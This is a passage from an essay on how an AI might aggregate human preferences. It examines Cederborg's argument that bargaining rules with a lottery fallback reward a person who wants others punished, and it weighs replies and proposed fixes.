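If hell is H times as bad as heaven is good, the Nash rule gives him a share of 0.01 + H/10,000, up to a maximum of 100%. In Yudkowsky's case, being willing to create hell therefore doubles his share from 1% to 2%. It is unpleasant that the rule rewards him for wanting to hurt people, but he gets far less than the entire future. The Nash rule protects the others because it multiplies everyone's gains together, so anything he gains at their expense lowers the other 99 factors in the product.

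The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives no such weight to the number of people on each side. The 99 all have the same range, so the result is the same as if they were one person. The other man's range is about as long as theirs, so he gets about half of everything. When hell gets worse, their range grows, so a given loss takes up a smaller part of it and he gets more.

In Yudkowsky's case, the normalized sum gives nothing to the man who wants to create hell, because the other 99 people each have almost the same weight as he does and outvote him. If he had been harmless, each of them would have had about 99 times his weight, due to the double counting that worried Armstrong. His wish to create hell removes this advantage by lengthening their ranges about a hundredfold. The sum gives him everything only when hell is about 9,800 times as bad as heaven is good. At that point, putting zero at the lottery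 has the same fault as putting it at the worst outcome, since the people with the most to fear have lost almost all their weight.

The danger therefore depends both on using the lottery as a floor and on the rule that chooses among the outcomes above it. The floor was meant to guarantee the 99 nearly what they would get if they were in charge, but one person in a hundred can lower that guarantee from 0.99 to below zero. A normalized sum without a floor gives them no such guarantee, but their greater numbers protect them until hell becomes extremely bad.

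Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had worked out when this happens under the Nash rule four years before Cederborg's post. They found that a theory with a probability of 1% could dictate the decision if the disagreement point were far worse than anything on offer for the probable theory, but not much worse for the improbable one. If we treat the 99 as a single theory with a probability of 99%, the hater gets everything under their formula once hell is 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good. They found it unclear whether real cases would meet their condition.

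Newberry and Ord thought the parliament resisted this kind of fanaticism, because a theory can't gain influence just by claiming that more decisions have high stakes. The hater can't gain influence this way, since his own stakes never rise above 1, but he gets it from how much everyone else has at stake if he is drawn.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that people like this are too rare to matter. If they make up a fraction p of the population, the largest share the others would agree to give them is p(1 + H), up to the whole. With one hater in 10,000 and hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good (H = 100), this is about 1% of everything. This is small, but it is about a hundred times their equal share. Rarity doesn't help if hell gets worse faster than the haters get rarer, and Cederborg expects a clever enough AI to keep finding something worse.

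A commenter compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. On this view, human utilities have a limit, and near that limit the lesser and the maximum punishment are almost equally bad, so the heretics would have no reason to accept the lesser to avoid the maximum. Cederborg answered that one person in a hundred, or even in a thousand, isn't a tiny chance. He also thinks the two punishments would be far apart, because heretics have to be able to understand only the lesser one.

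A limit helps less than the commenter suggests, because nothing in the 100-person example is worse than −100 and the others would still give up everything. The limit would have to be much tighter. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the hater could get at most 2%. Another commenter hoped for something like this because minds designed for happiness might not share evolved animals' tendency to suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves. But the AI first has to combine the wishes of people, who are evolved animals.

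Cederborg's milder example doesn't require an extreme hell. Steve wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in return for something harmless, such as extra influence over what happens to distant galaxies. The more severely he wants to punish people, the more they would be willing to give him to drop it, while someone who only wants an equal share gets nothing extra.

Another reply is that Yudkowsky's proposal consults people as they would be if they were better informed, and one commenter guessed that no human being would support eternal torture on reflection. This guess is hard to test, and reflection could create hatred as well as remove it. In an example from Cederborg, Jeff campaigns for animals and believes he opposes all suffering, because he assumes that everyone would agree with him if they knew the facts. When he learns that many people would go on eating meat even after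 careful reflection, he decides that they are wicked and should be punished.

This also makes it harder to exclude such people. The commenter who proposed doing so recognized that excluding people makes it harder to agree on what an AI should aim for, and could even lead to war, but thought fanatics were too unpopular for this to matter. But nobody can tell Jeff from Todd before the AI extrapolates their wishes, and almost anyone with strong moral views could be accused of fanaticism. If the AI screened people afterwards, somebody would have to write the test in advance. That person would then be deciding whose values count, which the lottery was supposed to avoid.

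Cederborg's main answer is that all three replies leave the cause in place. Even in a population without religion or fanatics, the method gives the largest bonus to whoever is most determined to hurt others. He thinks this happens because the AI takes on other people's preferences about Steve, here an ordinary person, without giving Steve any real say in which ones. He proposes a rule under which a preference about Steve counts only if it is a concern for his well-being or if he approves of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would apply to everyone else.

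Under this rule, the hater in the 100-person example could still use everything for himself as dictator, but the AI would ignore his wish to hurt the others. The fallback returns to 0.99 for the others and 0.01 for him, and he gets 1%. Davidad's restriction allows the dictator to choose only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. It has the same effect if everyone would be at 0 without the AI.

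The rule is harder to apply outside the example. A fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save a heretic's soul, and would describe the wish to punish as concern for the heretic's well-being. Most ordinary conflicts also involve preferences about other people. If Ben wants Ana to stop playing the trumpet at night, his preference is partly about her and partly about his own sleep. Letting Ana veto it because it is about her would deny Ben a reasonable claim. But if it counts because it is also about his sleep, a fanatic can likewise claim to lose sleep when heretics go unpunished.

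The designers could also drop the lottery. Cederborg points out that a parliament that decides by simple majority would let 51% of people do anything they liked to the other 49%, so the lottery was a response to a real problem. But it gives the hater a power that he wouldn't have in any actual negotiation. If 99 people were bargaining with somebody who wanted to torture them, they would restrain him or go ahead without him rather than agree to draw lots with him. Nalebuff defended the ordinary disagreement point as what people will get if they refuse to agree. They won't get the lottery in that case, so the 99 have no reason of their own to offer the hater anything for giving up his chance of winning it.
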